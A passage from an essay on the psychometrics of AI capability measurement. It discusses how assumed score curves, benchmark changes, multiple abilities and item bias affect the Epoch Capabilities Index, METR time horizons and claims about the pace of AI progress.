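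Lewis sees a trade-off between Mokken scaling, which fits most data but has no units, and the Rasch model, which has proper units but measures success at answering questions. Those units may not match the ability the questions are meant to measure. For example, the best chess programs would never lose to a person, so their odds of avoiding defeat are practically infinite, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess. The ECI has some of both problems because it allows varying slopes and assumes one shape of curve.

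### How the assumed curve shapes the ECI

Ho and colleagues started from the idea that a benchmark score rises in a straight line with capability, except where the benchmark is too easy or too hard. They used the S-shaped logistic curve as a smooth version of this. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 88% on this curve represents two units of capability, and a rise from 88% to 98% represents almost two more. On a straight line, the second rise would represent about a quarter as much capability as the first (10 points compared with 38).

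The available scores can't settle which curve is right. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the data about as well (R² of 0.868) as the logistic curve (0.864). On its own, this is a minor problem. The ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' plain rank order, so a graph of progress would look much the same with another reasonable curve.

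Changes in the benchmarks matter more. Suppose models go from 20% to 60% on a new benchmark within a year. Either the models improved a lot, or the benchmark is steep and covers only a narrow range of ability. Epoch's calculation uses the models' other scores to separate these explanations, but it assumes that the curves relating scores to ability differ only in position and steepness from one benchmark to another. Benchmark designers also try to write tests that separate current models, so the benchmarks change along with the models.

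The ECI began to rise faster in 2024, at about the time companies were releasing their first reasoning models and benchmark authors were publishing many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards were about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. He suggests that the scale may have started to give more weight to what the new models did best. If a model gains 10 units in reasoning and none in general knowledge, an index that weights the two equally rises by 5, but an index based only on reasoning rises by 10.

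The calculation may have accounted correctly for the steeper benchmarks, in which case the acceleration Epoch found is real. Lewis supports his account with WeirdML, a benchmark with a gentle slope that showed no acceleration, but one benchmark is weak evidence. He calls his own case inconclusive, and that seems right. Epoch's finding is uncertain, but nobody has refuted it.

Time horizons also began to grow faster in 2024, but the two scales may agree because they have the same flaw. METR's suite combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the longer ones probably separate models more sharply. A model whose success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 95% goes from 35% to 60% on tasks that need ten such steps in a row. Steady progress on single steps would then look like an acceleration once models reached the longer tasks.

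### Is time a natural unit?

METR reports a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute gain between them is larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this absurd and concludes that capability isn't proportional to the horizon.

The 719-minute figure is an uncertain estimate, as an earlier section explained, and on the 80% horizon the step is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But any steady exponential eventually leads to the same result, because each doubling adds as much as all earlier progress combined. Opus 4.5's horizon was also more than double that of Opus 4.1. The oddity disappears on a logarithmic scale, where going from one minute to 293 takes 8.2 doublings and going from 293 to 719 takes 1.3.

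Lewis thinks the logarithmic scale is closer to what people mean by ability, because the time a person needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task. A doctoral student in mathematics might need an hour for an exam question that would take most adults weeks of study, but few people would conclude that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. Research on human response times also finds that differences in ability tend to multiply the time a task takes.

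Vaintrob argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that time is a natural unit. A typical benchmark is a collection of tasks with somewhat arbitrary weights, so how much improvement a 10-point gain represents depends on how many tasks the benchmark includes at that difficulty. Vaintrob counts time horizons among the exceptions because they estimate something in the real world. Employers also pay for work by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much.

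Lewis grants that this economic reading is reasonable but doubts that the link is close. Horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, but METR's studies of software engineers found that AI's effect on their speed ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats. Horizons also depend on whom METR times. On tasks taken from maintaining METR's code, its own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired.

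Opus 4.6's estimated horizon is about 2.5 times that of Opus 4.5. This ratio is a meaningful comparison of task lengths, but it doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 is 2.5 times as capable.

A LessWrong commenter objected to the essay that the problem goes away if everyone takes the logarithm of the horizon, which turns the trend into a straight line. Lewis answered that a straight line is easier to read but doesn't show whether capability follows the horizon or its logarithm. The data can't show this either. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, each gain of about 0.19 units corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon, so steady progress on their scale is exponential growth in the time horizon. A graph of the ECI therefore can't disprove a graph of time horizons, or vice versa.

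The same choice arises for C-test ONE, the test of sequence puzzles described earlier. Hernández-Orallo presents its bits as a ratio scale, with a true zero, that could properly measure the pace of AI progress. GPT-5.6 Sol's ability of about 160 bits is 1.8 times Claude Haiku 4.5's 87. But each bit doubles the number of search steps, so the 73-bit difference corresponds to about 10²² times as many steps. Bits have a clearer meaning than ECI points, but both ratios are correct, and the definition of difficulty doesn't determine which one is the ratio of the models' capabilities.

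The assumed curve can also distort the horizons. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It failed every task between two and four hours long, where METR had only six samples, and those failures pulled the whole curve down.

Lewis describes a case in which a model gets a lower rating for doing better. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its 50% horizon by about 25%, because the extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. This could lower the model's rank as well as its level if a competitor is close.

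### One ability or many?

The ECI and the time horizon each give a model a single number. A single number works best if one main ability accounts for most of the results. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain this. A single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of mental tests.

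The share is often higher for AI models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. It treats this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

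A large factor doesn't prove that a single ability produces the scores. Speed and safety are correlated across cars because newer cars tend to be faster and safer, even though no single part causes both. New AI models likewise improve on most tests at once, partly because companies train them with more data and computing power. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so the trend over time explains some of the pattern but leaves most of it unexplained.

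Model size is another shared cause of scores on different tasks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and it tended to be higher for larger models. When Kearns first converted the scores to log-odds, two large factors appeared, accounting for 41% and 37% of the shared variation. The number of abilities an analyst finds therefore depends partly on the curve they assume relates ability to score.

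The general factor may also be getting weaker. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that its share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 and 64% among those released after September 2024. But the later group contains only four models, too few to establish a decline.

Some abilities, such as creativity, don't reduce to general reasoning. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on six kinds of creative task and found a single creativity factor. The factor remained after the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so a reasoning score doesn't fully explain why some models are more creative than others.

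The largest of these analyses, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), supports both sides. It covers more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. Its preferred statistical model has a strong general factor and a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks. The general factor rose steadily with model size. The separate factor for following instructions depended almost entirely on how developers had tuned their models, and some tuning that raised it was associated with lower scores on the factor for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories.

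A single number can separate strong models from weak ones and still be a poor guide to which model is best. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor alone, their ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's. But only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, while 64% of the bottom 1% stayed in the bottom 1%.

One LessWrong commenter wants people to accept that capability has many dimensions and to treat any usable single number as a lucky accident. The *ADELE technical blog* argues for a profile across ADeLe's 18 scales. A profile avoids having to weight coding against writing, but each scale still needs units, so it doesn't answer Michell's objection.

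### Items that are easy for people and hard for models

A scale shared by people and models also needs invariance, which means that its items work the same way for both groups. An item shows differential item functioning if equally able test-takers from two groups have different chances of success on it.

Suppose some items ask the test-taker to trace a tangled cable in a photograph. On the Rasch scale, these items have a difficulty of −2 for people and 2 for models. Judging by the rest of the test, a person and a model each have an ability of 0. The person passes 88% of the cable items and the model passes 12%. An analyst who pools equal numbers of people and models will estimate a single difficulty of about 0 and expect both to pass half the cable items.

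If five of the test's ten items are of this kind and the other five have a difficulty of 0, the person should score about 6.9 and the model about 3.1. On the pooled scale, those scores correspond to abilities of 0.8 and −0.8, although the two do equally well on the other five items. If the test-maker replaces the cable items with ones that favour models to the same degree, such as questions about obscure facts, the model leads by the same 1.6 units. The gap on the shared scale then depends more on which items the test-maker chose than on who is more able.

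Psychometricians look for such items by comparing people from different groups who have the same score on the items they believe to be fair. This works when only a few items are biased. When half of them are, an analyst can't tell from the results alone which half is fair, because they could equally well take the cable items as the standard and call the others biased. Lewis illustrates this with a bat scientist who credits humans with "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar".

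Sachdeva and Boudol found a related mismatch when they placed ten questions about hateful comments on two scales, one based on people's ratings and one on AI models' ratings. The questions about respect, attacks and insults had similar spacing on both scales, but those about dehumanising language, violence and genocide were much further apart on the AI scale, and two questions swapped places. The two scales still ranked the comments in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. The AI models were rating comments rather than being tested, so this is only indirect evidence about benchmarks.

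The relative difficulty of items can also differ between models. Vaintrob describes FrontierMath results in which one Gemini 3 model solved about 40% of the problems in the three easier tiers and 20% in the hardest, while another solved about 60% and 5%. No single order of difficulty fits both models well. The four-axis version of the ECI, described earlier, partly allows for such differences.

### Ranks, levels and rates

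These objections do different amounts of damage to different claims:

| Problem | Ranks | Levels | Rates of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ability may have an order but no amounts | unaffected | unaffected if described by tasks | meaningless |
| The shape of the curve is an assumption | mostly unaffected, except for close competitors | estimated thresholds can move | depend on the curve |
| New benchmarks replace old ones | safe for models that took the same tests | safe for a fixed set of tasks | hard to separate from changes in the tests |
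| Models have several abilities | unreliable near the top | need a level for each ability | can differ for each ability |
| Items work differently for different groups | can reverse | may not carry over from people to models | change with the mix of items |

The choice of unit affects claims about rates of progress the most. Suppose the best time horizon is one hour in the first year, then two, four and eight hours in the following years. Progress is accelerating if it is measured in hours, because the yearly gains are one, two and four hours, but it is constant if it is measured in doublings. Measuring the horizons more accurately would not settle which unit to use.

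Some claims about speed don't depend on the unit. If one company took 12 months to get from a four-hour horizon to an eight-hour one and another took six, the second was faster over that stretch on any scale that keeps the order. The date a model first completed a specified task is also the same whatever the scale.

Lewis recommends replacing questions about capability in general with more specific ones. Someone worried about AI and cybersecurity could look at the number of incidents, the price of insurance against them and the results of hacking tests. For AI as a whole, he considers economic measures such as employment the least bad, because people care about them for their own sake. Their main drawback is that they may not change until long after models become capable of causing the change.
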